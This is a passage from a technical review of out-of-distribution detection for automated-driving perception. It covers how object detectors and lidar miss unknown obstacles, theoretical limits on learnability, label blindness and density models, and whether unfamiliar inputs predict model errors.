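|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, GEN | Near | 26% | 14% | 60% |
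| | Far | 11% | 9% | 80% |
| | Farther | 3% | 2% | 95% |
| YOLOv8, maximum softmax | Near | 11% | 32% | 57% |
| | Far | 6% | 19% | 76% |
| | Farther | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| RT-DETR, Mahalanobis distance | Near | 23% | 1% | 76% |
| | Far | 7% | 1% | 93% |
| | Farther | 25% | 0% | 75% |

Montoya and colleagues conclude that near-distribution objects are easier to locate but more easily confused with known classes, while detectors mostly miss classes that are less similar to the known ones. This qualifies the common claim that detectors miss only near-distribution inputs. Near-distribution classes are generally harder in whole-image classification, but an object detector draws a box around a zebra because it looks enough like a horse, so the monitor can flag it.

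Even in the near sets, detectors drew no box around at least half of the unknown objects, whichever detector and score the system used. Confusion with a known class was a secondary problem. RT-DETR was an exception to the trend, locating more objects in the farther COCO set than in the far one. The 9% average for feature-based monitors depends heavily on this detector. These monitors found 15% to 25% of the farther objects with RT-DETR, but only 1% to 6% with Faster R-CNN.

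A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss almost all unknown objects. With Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K, a monitor that uses activations from an inner layer had an AUROC of 0.97 on the farther COCO pictures but found only 4% of the unknown objects. The AUROC was high because the monitor recognised most of the object detector's few boxes as wrong, but many of those boxes did not surround an unknown object. With the same object detector, 74% of the objects GEN flagged in the near COCO set were real unknown objects, compared with 23% in the farther set. Some of the remaining flags may also be correct, since COCO and OpenImages don't label every object.

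The results are a poor estimate of how often a car would overlook an obstacle. The near and far sets exist only for Pascal VOC, and the driving detectors were tested on general photographs rather than street scenes. A detector trained on traffic may draw no box in a photograph of a living room but still draw one around a sofa on a motorway. The detectors trained on BDD100K were also weaker on familiar test images, with an average precision of 31% to 33%, compared with 49% to 70% for Pascal VOC. They may therefore have missed some unknown objects because they miss many objects in general.

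The share of unknown objects without a box also depends on the confidence threshold below which the detector discards boxes. Montoya and colleagues used the threshold that gave the best results on familiar images. A lower threshold would keep more boxes, so the monitor could find more unknown objects, but it would also have to process more boxes that contain no object.

### Vans and trucks beside cars

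Most of the staged obstacles are far from any known class. Cars in traffic also encounter objects that closely resemble a known class, such as an unusual delivery vehicle. Nekrasov and colleagues contrast their obstacles with those in CODA, 1,500 images from three driving datasets in which unusual objects occurred naturally. They consider CODA's objects near-distribution because drivers encounter them comparatively often.

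Qutub, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Situation Monitor* that a monitor should not raise an alarm for near inputs. They class images from another driving dataset as near and general photographs as far. They count an alarm on a near image as a false alarm because a perception model should generalise to other streets. By this standard, a detector is correct to pass an image whose appearance has changed slightly.

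One monitor uses an object detector with two copies of its final layers. Both copies predict a box for each object, and training rewards them for agreeing on boxes that match a real object and disagreeing on boxes that don't. Another training term makes their class scores differ, because two identical copies would be useless. On the vehicle, the monitor measures how far apart the two predictions are in position and size, then averages the result over the image. A large average indicates that the scene is unfamiliar.

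Qutub and colleagues trained one version on KITTI and another on BDD100K, and used COCO as the far data.

| Training data | AUROC, ordinary confidence | AUROC, monitor | Familiar images flagged when 95% of COCO images are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.41 | 0.98 | 10.3% |
| BDD100K | 0.25 | 0.996 | 1.2% |

The ordinary confidence scores were worse than chance at telling general photographs from street scenes. The monitor did much better, but the task is easy, and a car's front camera will rarely record indoor scenes such as kitchens. On other driving datasets, the monitor's scores largely overlapped with those on KITTI, as intended. Qutub and colleagues did not measure the object detector's accuracy on those datasets, so they didn't test whether the monitor was right not to flag the images.

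In the supplement to *Situation Monitor*, Qutub and colleagues tested the monitor on new classes rather than new datasets. They removed all images with vans and trucks from the KITTI training data, kept the cars, and checked whether the monitor flagged vans and trucks as novel. It struggled to do so. They attribute this to the vehicles' resemblance to cars and describe it as consistent with the monitor's purpose.

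Labeling a van as a car is reasonable if the rest of the system needs only what the two have in common. To follow a van, the system needs the van's position, size and speed. If the bounding box fits the van, the wrong label hardly affects the correct following distance.

Giving an unfamiliar object a known label is not reasonable if the label leads to wrong assumptions. An articulated truck needs more room than a car to turn at a junction. If the model boxes only the cab, the planner may treat the trailer's space as free. A horse-drawn carriage labelled as a car may have a perfect box, but the planner could predict that it will accelerate like a car when the light turns green. The review of 3D applications by Li and colleagues gives the examples of a vehicle with a trailer or a large bull bar, which belongs to a known class but has a feature missing from the training data.

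The acceptable cases therefore depend on how accurate the box and the predicted movement were, and the experiment did not measure either. It also had the blind spot that Montoya and colleagues describe, because it counted a van only if the object detector drew a box overlapping it.

In a second experiment, Qutub and colleagues removed pedestrians, seated people and cyclists from the training data. They classed these as far objects because nothing in the remaining data resembled them. The monitor should therefore have flagged them, and a miss could not be excused as harmless confusion with a similar known object. Qutub and colleagues report that the monitor's performance was not particularly high, but call the results encouraging. The network had also started from weights pre-trained on general images, which may well have included people, so people may not have been entirely new to it.

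### Lidar

A lidar can detect an object without recognising it, because a tyre reflects laser pulses just as a car does. But small objects are harder to detect because they return few points. If neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically, the gaps between points at 20 m are 7 cm and 14 cm, and a tyre lying flat on the road returns roughly 9 to 18 points. At 50 m, the gaps are 17 cm and 35 cm, and the tyre returns three or four points in a single row, or none if it lies between two rows.

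*Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, 2022) describes OSIS as the first detector of unknown objects for lidar point clouds. OSIS uses a top-down view of the scan to compute features that are similar for points on the same object, whatever its class. It assigns points that match a typical member of a known class to that class, then groups the remaining points into unknown objects. Unlike the monitors in *FindMeIfYouCan*, it doesn't need an object to have been boxed as a known class first. However, it has very little to group when an object such as a tyre has only three lidar points.

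Rain makes this worse by making the point cloud sparser and noisier and weakening the returned signal. Bogdoll and colleagues report on a monitor that estimates how badly rain has degraded a scan. On simulated data, its score had a rank correlation of up to 0.82 with rain intensity. Such a monitor could warn that small objects are likely to be missing, but it could not locate them.

The obstacle tests described above all use camera images. For lidar, Li and colleagues list general driving datasets that researchers reuse for OOD detection, such as KITTI, SemanticKITTI and nuScenes. These datasets record ordinary traffic, which includes many cars and pedestrians but few obstacles such as lost tyres, so results on them can't be compared directly with results on staged obstacles.

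### Detectors that take words as input

An open-vocabulary detector takes an image and a text prompt, such as "tyre" or "animal", and draws boxes around whatever matches the prompt, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of classes. One example is Grounding DINO, whose features the previous section used to detect fog. Its pre-training covers far more kinds of object than a driving dataset does, so it could draw a box around a camel that a detector trained on BDD100K would miss.

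Nekrasov and colleagues report that open-vocabulary detectors such as Grounding DINO were clearly better than conventional methods such as VOS at finding the unusual road objects in their benchmark. They still see much room for improvement, and all the detectors they discuss, including the open-vocabulary ones, have clear weaknesses in difficult conditions.

Choosing the prompt is also difficult. If the prompt is a list of object names, the model finds only the objects that someone thought to include. A general prompt such as "obstacle on the road" needs no list, but it could also match a manhole cover or a shadow, and the model may have learned the word "obstacle" from pictures that look nothing like a motorway.

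*Finding DINO* presents PROWL, a method that uses stored examples of features, called prototypes, instead of a text prompt. PROWL requires no training on driving data and is meant for both automated vehicles and trains. The paper starts from the premise that detectors trained for one setting still have difficulty distinguishing unknown objects from the background, which is also the main failure reported in *FindMeIfYouCan*.

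Broad pre-training also changes what a test of unfamiliar objects measures. Tyres, cardboard boxes and sheep are unfamiliar objects for a model trained only on Cityscapes, but they are common in internet photographs, so a model pre-trained on such photographs may find them because it recognises them. This is just as useful for driving, but it doesn't show that the model would find an object with no common name, such as a twisted piece of metal from a crashed trailer.

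## Why do detectors miss inputs close to the training distribution?

A detector reduces each image to one score, so it can separate two groups of images only if their scores differ. Suppose the scores of familiar images follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of OOD images follow the same curve shifted up by d. A threshold of 1.645 causes false alarms on 5% of the familiar images and gives the following results for different values of d:

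| Distance d between the means | OOD images missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 74% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 0.64 |

Changing the threshold doesn't remove the overlap. When the two means are one standard deviation apart (d = 1), a detector that catches 95% of the OOD images also flags 74% of the familiar ones, and a threshold halfway between the means misclassifies 31% of each group. Real scores don't have to follow bell curves. Keser and colleagues' best detector for light fog missed 36% of the images, but it would have missed about 55% if its scores had followed two equal bell curves with the same AUROC. Still, wherever the scores overlap, reducing both kinds of error requires a better score or more information, such as several frames in a row.

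### What familiar data alone can teach

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines mathematically whether a good enough algorithm, with enough training data, could always find a score without this overlap. The algorithm trains only on familiar examples and is then tested in a situation, which consists of a familiar distribution, an OOD distribution and the share of inputs that are OOD. Detection is learnable for a collection of situations if a single algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible error as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for the whole collection.

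If the collection contains every possible situation, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where all the available detectors make the same decisions, because familiar and OOD images can overlap. Suppose 20% of the familiar images and 20% of the OOD images show the same faint haze, and all the others are easy to classify. A detector can either accept the hazy images and miss 20% of the OOD images, or flag them and raise false alarms on 20% of the familiar ones.

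| Share of OOD images on the road | Total error if hazy images pass | Total error if hazy images are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 19.8% |
| 90% | 18% | 2% |

The better choice depends on how common OOD images are, and the training images contain no information about that. Which OOD inputs will turn up is also unknown, and even the best ranking of images depends on it. In a longer version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar impossibility results for AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common OOD images are.

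Fang and colleagues prove that, even without the overlap, detection is not learnable when three conditions hold: the available detectors have limited complexity (a finite VC dimension), for any given input at least one of them can flag it, and there is no upper limit on how many inputs they can accept. Many common designs meet the second condition. For fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only a finite number of different images, but that number is too large for the guarantee to have practical value.

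Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached more hopeful results by considering the distance between familiar and OOD inputs. If every OOD input lies more than a fixed distance τ from every possible familiar input, their general procedure reduces to accepting a new input when it lies within τ of some training example. This rule rejects every OOD input and, with enough training data, accepts almost every familiar one. It is the nearest-neighbour method with k = 1 and a threshold of τ.

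No algorithm works in every case if the two groups don't overlap but the gap between them can be arbitrarily small. A smaller gap also requires denser training data. Halving the gap doubles the number of examples needed to cover a line, but in ten dimensions it multiplies the number by about 1,000. Garov and Chaudhuri found other cases where detection is possible, such as when the groups don't overlap and the density of one of them changes smoothly. They suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have such properties.

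Although none of these theorems predicts the miss rate of a particular detector, they explain why the guarantees favour far-OOD inputs. An image of a kitchen is far from any street scene, but there is no clear boundary between light fog and the dull mornings already in the training data.

### Overlap in the features

A slightly hazy image could come from a dull morning or a fog bank, because the two conditions can look the same. Often, though, two images are clearly different and only the features the network extracts from them overlap.

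Li and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely above chance, although people can easily tell dogs from cats. Training did not require the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so the features of the dogs lay almost entirely among those of the cats. A perception model that has learned pedestrians but not scooter riders could fail in the same way.

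Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" to measure how much of the difference remains in the features of larger networks. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and OOD images, which a real detector cannot be. They call the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 the irreducible error. On ImageNet-OOD, even the largest version of DINOv2 had an irreducible error of more than 5%, so the oracle wrongly ranked more than one in 20 pairs of a familiar and an OOD image.

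"Irreducible" is a little too strong. The oracle is linear and uses features from only one layer, so a more flexible classifier, or one that also uses earlier layers, might find differences it misses. The result is still important because the oracle had examples of exactly the images it was supposed to detect.

Real detectors do much worse than the oracle, and Li and colleagues attribute much of the gap to irrelevant features. Suppose a network outputs 768 uncorrelated features, each with a variance of 1 on familiar images, and an unfamiliar object raises one of them by 3. A detector that used only this feature would miss 9% of such objects at a 5% false alarm rate, as in the first row of the table above. The Mahalanobis distance gives all 768 features equal weight. The squared distance averages 768 on familiar images, with a standard deviation of about 39, and the object raises that average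 by only 9. A detector using this distance would miss about 92% of such objects at the same false alarm rate.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant features on four ImageNet classifiers. They compressed the features to between 32 and 256 directions, computed from both familiar and OOD images, and kept the number that worked best. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the best directions differed for each OOD dataset. For one network, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on pictures of textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs. A manufacturer would therefore need to know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect before choosing the right features.

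Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, measured a similar gap in 19 tests on documents, text and small images. A linear classifier with access to OOD examples reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and detectors without such access usually fell short. The gap was 0.001 for one far-OOD pair, between 0.02 and 0.10 for most near-OOD tests, and 0.29 for the hardest. It had almost no correlation with an independent measure of how close the OOD inputs were to the training distribution. An earlier version of the paper reported a strong correlation, but Balachandran retracted it after finding that its measure of closeness was itself a detection score.

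### What training without labels leaves out

If learning to separate a few classes discards too much information, self-supervised training might keep more. It trains the network on a task that needs no human labels, such as recognising that two altered crops come from the same photograph. Keser and colleagues detected bad weather using features from DINO networks, which were trained this way.

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that this approach has a blind spot of its own. They divide the input into two independent parts, x₁ and x₂. The training task depends only on x₁, while the labels that determine what is familiar depend only on x₂. If training compresses the input as far as the task allows, the resulting features z satisfy

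I(x₂; z) = 0

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The features then contain nothing about the labels, so no score computed from them can detect a new label. Choosing different familiar classes doesn't help as long as the choice depends only on x₂. Yang, Yu and Desell call this label blindness.

Their example uses photographs of faces, some with unfamiliar expressions. A self-supervised network can match two crops of a face by hair, skin and background, and the network in their example made little use of the eyebrows and mouth. Similarly, a network might match crops of a street scene by façades and parked cars and retain little information about whether a police officer is waving traffic through or stopping it.

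The proof assumes complete independence and perfect compression, which real training rarely achieves. Yang, Yu and Desell extend the argument with Fano's inequality, which gives the minimum error rate for a given amount of information about the label. With ten equally likely labels and features that contain no information about them, any classifier gets at least 90% wrong. With half a bit of information, the minimum is still about 58%. Features that contain only a little information about the label are therefore not enough for reliable predictions.

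Most benchmarks would not reveal this failure because they take familiar and OOD images from different datasets. A detector can then succeed by using differences in background, camera or style. Yang, Yu and Desell propose an "adjacent" test, which randomly divides the labels of a single dataset into familiar and OOD ones, so the two groups of images come from the same source and differ only in their labels. In their experiments, existing self-supervised and unsupervised methods fail under the conditions that the theory describes, and detectors that rely on a broadly pre-trained network without further training can fail similarly.

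Features learned from labels and features learned through self-supervision omit different information, so a detector that used both would cover more cases. However, it would require more computation on the vehicle and have more irrelevant features to deal with.

### The conflict with robustness

Developers deliberately remove the signal that a detector would need to notice changes in weather and light. They want a perception model to find a car in fog as reliably as in sunshine, so they may add artificial fog to some of the training images and keep the labels. The training loss is lowest when the model gives the same answer for the clear and foggy copies, and the easiest way to achieve that is often to give both copies similar features. If the features become identical, so does every score computed from them, and the AUROC for separating clear from foggy images is 0.5.

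Network design has a similar effect. A convolutional network applies the same filters across an image, which helps it recognise a car wherever it appears. Li and colleagues argue that using a model's predictions to detect covariate shift directly conflicts with this goal, since a good model's predictions should stay the same under such a shift.

The conflict is real but narrower than it appears. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), an enlarged version of the OpenOOD benchmark, reports that data augmentation, or altering the training images, improved OOD detection. Yang and colleagues also found in the first version that simple augmentation could give the best scores. Both versions test how well detectors recognize new classes. An unfamiliar object may stand out more clearly from the scene around it if fog no longer changes the features much.

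The enlarged benchmark also includes a "full-spectrum" test, in which known classes still count as familiar when their appearance changes. For example, a detector has to accept a car in fog while still flagging an object from an unknown class, such as a tyre, in the same conditions. The test was a significant challenge for every method compared, including those that did well on the ordinary test.

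Training for robustness therefore helps an alarm meant to detect tyres but harms one meant to detect fog. The effect is partial, because real models remain somewhat sensitive to weather. A developer who needs both alarms can keep the perception model robust and compute the weather alarm from other features or from a simple measurement of contrast.

### Density and membership

Density models seem to avoid these problems because they don't depend on labels or on a training task. But the probability that an image is OOD depends on a ratio,

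p_OOD(x) / p(x)

where p is the density of familiar images and p_OOD is the density of OOD images. A density model knows only p. A rare image may still be familiar if OOD images like it are even rarer, and a common type of image may be suspicious if it is much more common among OOD images.

Li and colleagues show the consequence with two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. Familiar inputs have a mean of 0 and OOD inputs have a mean of 2. A perfect density model of the familiar inputs is centred on 0. It gives −1 and 1 the same score, although OOD inputs are far more likely to be near 1, and its AUROC is 0.855. A badly wrong model centred far to the left ranks larger values as more unfamiliar. That is the best possible ranking for these inputs, so the AUROC rises to 0.921. The best model for detection depends on where the OOD inputs are. If their mean were −2 instead, the same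 wrong model would have an AUROC of only 0.079.

The same thing happened with real features. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class, as the Mahalanobis method does, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with a spherical one. With each step, the model fitted the in-distribution images less well but detected ImageNet-OOD images better. In another experiment, they trained normalising flows on photographs of faces. Beyond a certain point, flows that fitted the faces better were worse at detecting general photographs.

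Density also depends on how developers choose to measure the input. Suppose brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the training images, so that every value has the same density. If a developer records the square of the brightness instead, an image with a brightness of 0.1 gets nine times the density of one with 0.9, even though neither image has become more or less familiar.

The number of subtypes has a similar effect. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns the frequency of each breed would treat a typical dog as about 100 times more unusual than a typical cat, although both are familiar.

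Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), among others, found that generative models of whole images can give OOD images a higher density than familiar ones. One explanation is that the densest point of a distribution need not be typical of it. Suppose images have 768 independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the density is highest at the centre. Almost every familiar image still lies about √768, or 27.7, from the centre. A detector could therefore flag images that are unusually near to or far from the centre.

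However, Li and colleagues object that distance is an arbitrary quantity to test. An image whose features all equal 1 lies at exactly the typical distance of 27.7, so a test based on distance would accept it. But its average feature value is 1, while the averages of familiar images mostly stay within 0.07 of 0, so a test based on the average would flag it.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue instead that small errors in the estimated density are enough to cause such failures, even when the familiar and OOD images don't overlap. If they are right, better density models should eventually solve the problem. The experiments by Li and colleagues count against this, at least for features, because the models that fitted familiar data better were often worse at detection. But a model that fits familiar images well may still estimate density inaccurately elsewhere, where the OOD images may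 lie.

Density models can still be useful. Normalising flows, for example, helped detect light fog, but a good fit to the training data would not have been enough to predict that success.

### Larger networks and current scores

A larger network trained on broader data should have more features in which an unfamiliar object can differ from familiar ones. Fort and colleagues showed in 2021 that large-scale pre-training helps detection, and later work has confirmed it. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar pictures. The maximum logit score then missed 80% of ImageNet-OOD pictures with ResNet-50, an older network trained only on ImageNet, and 45% with the largest DINOv2 network.

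Part of the improvement may come from the networks' familiarity with the test images. ImageNet-OOD's images come from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K had a sudden jump in AUROC on these images, while their accuracy on the known classes barely changed.

Recent scores on general photographs still differ greatly between near-OOD and far-OOD datasets. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) gives results for detectors with ImageNet as the familiar data. SSB-hard and NINCO are near-OOD datasets, and the other three are far-OOD. The table shows the share of OOD images that detectors miss when they accept 95% of familiar images.

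| Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 75% | 61% | 27% | 53% | 44% |
| Energy | 71% | 52% | 13% | 47% | 28% |
| GEN | 69% | 49% | 12% | 40% | 24% |
| Nearest neighbours | 81% | 59% | 18% | 40% | 31% |
| ViM | 73% | 44% | 3% | 41% | 20% |

ViM combines the logits with a measure of how much of the feature list falls outside the main directions of the training features. It missed 3% of the iNaturalist pictures but 73% of those in SSB-hard. It improved on maximum softmax, one of the oldest scores, by 24 percentage points on iNaturalist and about one point on SSB-hard. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) explains that SSB-hard is difficult because its classes differ from the familiar ones only in fine details. It also reports that most other methods performed poorly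 on this dataset with DINOv2 features in a full-spectrum test.

A detector can do worse on far inputs than on near ones. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) tested scores on ConvNeXt-B, another image classifier. GEN showed the usual order, with an average AUROC of 0.83 on the near datasets and 0.90 on the far ones. Energy had 0.65 on the near datasets and 0.53 on the far ones, hardly better than chance. Adding the paper's own signal, computed from a subspace of the features, reduced the share of near images that GEN missed from 59% to 53%.

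Results are much better on other pairs of datasets. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) used the Mahalanobis distance, without labels, on features from DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2. On the hardest of nine pairs, the AUROC rose from 0.864 with the small network to 0.923 with the medium one and 0.970 with the large one. On most of the other pairs, it was close to 1 at every network size. On one pair, it fell slightly as the network grew, from 0.997 to 0.983.

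These results can be reconciled with label blindness, because a detector can use differences in style between two datasets, and the adjacent test removes most of those differences. Detecting a tyre on a familiar street is closer to the adjacent test, since the camera, the road and the light stay the same.

Combining several scores has not removed the weakness either. Li and colleagues added the maximum softmax score to the Mahalanobis distance, which helped some networks on textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. If the features of dogs and cats coincide, so do the logits computed from them, and neither score nor their sum can distinguish the two animals.

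### Learning from outliers

Training with examples of OOD inputs can change the features themselves, so it could separate the dogs from the cats. Its success depends on which examples developers choose. Li and colleagues trained a network on two known classes, keyboards and porcupines, and an extra class for everything unfamiliar, using cups and skyscrapers as its examples. The network classified bottles and cans as unfamiliar because they resemble cups. It failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like anything in the extra class.

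The training did not help with hamsters, the near-OOD case here. Similarly, a perception model that has learned to flag tyres and boxes may flag a lost crate but still label a horse-drawn carriage as a car.

Outlier exposure can also make the perception model less robust. Li and colleagues compared two small networks trained on CIFAR-10, one of which was also trained with pictures of other objects as outliers. The outliers improved detection on most datasets with new classes, but not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look nothing like the outliers. They also reduced accuracy on known classes, by more than 10% when the appearance of those classes was changed. This is probably because the network learned to be uncertain about a wide range of pictures, some of which resembled distorted versions of the known classes.

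A loss of that size would be unacceptable in a car that has to recognise pedestrians in haze. Driving models are much larger and may not lose as much, but the two-point loss that Shoeb and colleagues measured does not cover accuracy in bad weather. A separate module such as UEM avoids this loss, but it relies on features that may not distinguish the unfamiliar object from familiar ones.

Synthetic outliers close to the familiar data are meant to cover the region where the hamsters were missed. Those from VOS should help with objects whose features lie just outside a known class's cluster, but outliers at the edge of the cat cluster don't represent the dogs in the earlier experiment, whose features lay in the middle of it. With SynOOD, a picture of a dog-like animal could in principle teach a network a new distinction. Developers would still need to generate the right near object, which is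 difficult because an object can resemble a car in many ways without being one.

### Mistakes in the benchmarks

Some apparent failures on near-OOD inputs come from mistakes in the test. Balachandran found one while checking a detector on scanned documents. The detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance, on memos that the test counted as OOD. But memos were one of the classes the model had learned, and the detector's set of familiar examples included them, so the detector was correct to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC on memos rose to 0.911.

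After such a leak, a classifier with access to the labels can separate the leaked class almost perfectly, because the model has learned that class, while a detector without labels does badly. Balachandran turned this difference into a test that raises a warning if the classifier's AUROC is at least 0.95 and the detector's is below 0.65. In controlled cases, the test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and gave one false warning in 32 clean cases.

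Balachandran then applied the test to 24 standard pairs of datasets. It gave a warning for only one, a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. That pair has no leak, but it is hard for detectors because CIFAR-10's broad categories fall within the range of CIFAR-100's finer ones. This mistake is therefore unlikely to explain the poor near-OOD scores on standard benchmarks. The evidence is limited, though, because all 24 pairs used one of four networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the audit did not cover the larger ImageNet tests or street scenes.

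ImageNet tests do have a different kind of contamination. Balachandran cites earlier work in which more than half the pictures in some OOD datasets contained objects from known classes. The researchers who found this built NINCO as a hand-checked replacement, so its near-OOD results should be much less affected. The best detector in the table above still missed 44% of NINCO's pictures.

The out-of-distribution (OOD) set in a driving benchmark can include known classes, as *Lost and Found* does with the children and bicycles among its anomalies. The supposedly unfamiliar class can also leak into the training data. This would happen if a developer chose motorcycles as the unfamiliar class but fitted the detector to recordings that contained them.

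## Does an unfamiliar input mean that the perception model is wrong?

A perception model can give a right or wrong answer whether or not the input resembles its training data, so an unfamiliar input does not necessarily mean that the model is wrong.

| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A clear street with every person found | A pedestrian half hidden by a van and missed |
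| Unfamiliar input | Light fog, with the pedestrian still found | A lost tyre labelled as road |

An alarm helps only when the perception model is wrong. If a detector misses light fog but the model still finds the pedestrian, the miss does no harm, and an alarm would have slowed the car unnecessarily. The model can also miss a half-hidden pedestrian in a familiar scene, where even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would raise no alarm. Miss rates on OOD images therefore measure danger only to the extent that the unfamiliar inputs are also the ones the model gets wrong.

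### What a perfect detector would catch

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's scope as the set of inputs that it gets right:

D_f = {x | f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one. They argue that a monitor should reject any input outside this scope, and that researchers adopted OOD detection as a substitute for that task. The scope is specific to one model, so retraining the network changes it even if the training distribution stays the same.

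To test OOD detection as a substitute for error detection, they simulated a perfect OOD detector using the benchmark's own labels, so that it flagged every OOD image and passed every familiar one. They counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. The familiar data came from three collections of small pictures. They tested each collection with three sets of new classes, three changes of appearance (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three adversarial attacks, which are small alterations computed to make a network fail. With two networks, this gave 54 scenarios.

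For new classes, every alarm was justified because the classifier had no correct label for those images. But in most of these 18 scenarios, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, all on familiar images. For attacks and changes in appearance, it missed a larger share of the errors, and many of its alarms were for images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

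Guérin and colleagues' accuracy figures for one classifier on brightened pictures show how the result depends on the size of the change. The classifier's accuracy on the original pictures was 93.7%. The last two columns are calculated from these accuracies, assuming a perfect detector and equal numbers of original and brightened pictures.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened pictures | Errors caught | Alarms on wrong answers |
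|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 62% |

At a factor of 2, four out of five alarms would go off when the perception model is correct. Unfamiliarity is a poor predictor of error when the input has changed only slightly, so a detector that misses slight changes reduces safety less than one would expect from its miss rate.

The figures also depend on how common OOD inputs are. With the same classifier and equal numbers of familiar pictures and pictures of new classes, a perfect OOD detector would catch 94% of the errors. If only one picture in 100 showed a new class, it would catch 14%, because nearly all the errors would be on familiar pictures. Ordinary traffic is probably closer to the one-in-100 case. However, these percentages weight all errors equally, and overlooking a tyre at high speed can be worse than many small mistakes.

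Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that how well a monitor ranked at OOD detection did not reliably predict how well it ranked at catching the network's errors. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest box in feature space around the training examples of each class and flags anything outside. It caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at OOD detection. Leaving out training images that the network had misclassified raised its average share of errors caught over all 54 scenarios from 75% to 77%, while the share of its alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%.

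### Later evidence on novelty and error

Experiments on larger photographs support the distinction between unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports tests of 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50. Nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.88 for separating OOD images from familiar ones, but only 0.63 for separating the classifier's wrong answers on familiar images from its correct ones. Maximum softmax probability was much more sensitive to whether the answer was correct. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites three other studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection were generally weaker at finding errors.

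Researchers disagree about the remedy. Li and colleagues start from a similar mismatch, but they still aim to detect unfamiliar inputs and argue that the methods measure something else. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) follows Guérin and colleagues in judging a monitor by whether it rejects wrong answers, regardless of where the input came from. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes scoring a whole system on familiar and OOD inputs together, since a deployed system receives both.

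Judging monitors by the model's errors is clearly better when labelled test images exist. But the errors have to be known, a limit that Guérin and colleagues say little about. A manufacturer that has never tested its model in fog can't tell in advance whether an alarm there would be needless. "Wrong" also needs a tolerance in driving, because almost no segmentation map is correct in every pixel. Dario and colleagues therefore describe a model's scope as the inputs on which it is acceptably accurate.

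### Filtering Indian street scenes

Keser and colleagues tested whether segmentation models make more errors on less familiar street images. They trained three models on Cityscapes and ran them on the Indian Driving Dataset. Their monitor, a normalising flow on Grounding DINO's features, ranked the Indian images by similarity to Cityscapes. They then discarded the least similar images and measured accuracy again.

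The measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, intersection over union is the number of pixels that the model correctly assigns to the class, divided by the number that belong to the class, receive its label, or both. If 1,000 pixels show people and the model labels 900 pixels as people, 700 of them correctly, the intersection over union is 700/1,200, or 58%. The mIoU is the mean over all classes.

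| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58 | 45.85 | 34.22 |
| 75% | 44.73 | 46.81 | 35.40 |
| 50% | 46.86 | 48.35 | 36.59 |
| 25% | 49.38 | 50.52 | 38.36 |

Discarding images at random would leave the mIoU roughly unchanged, so the monitor's score does contain information about errors, even though the monitor had no access to the segmentation models. But using the score to discard three quarters of the images raises ResNet-50's mIoU by 5.8 points, which is less than the 9.4 points gained by replacing MobileNetV3 with ResNet-50 and keeping every image.

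The filter's first step, which removes the most unfamiliar quarter of the images, matters most for an alarm, because those are the images an alarm is meant to pick out. Removing them raised ResNet-50's mIoU by only 1.15 points. If mIoU were a plain average over images, the four quarters would score about 49, 44, 40 and 40, from most to least familiar. These numbers are rough because mIoU is not quite such an average, but they suggest that the out-of-distribution score hardly distinguished bad images from very bad ones.

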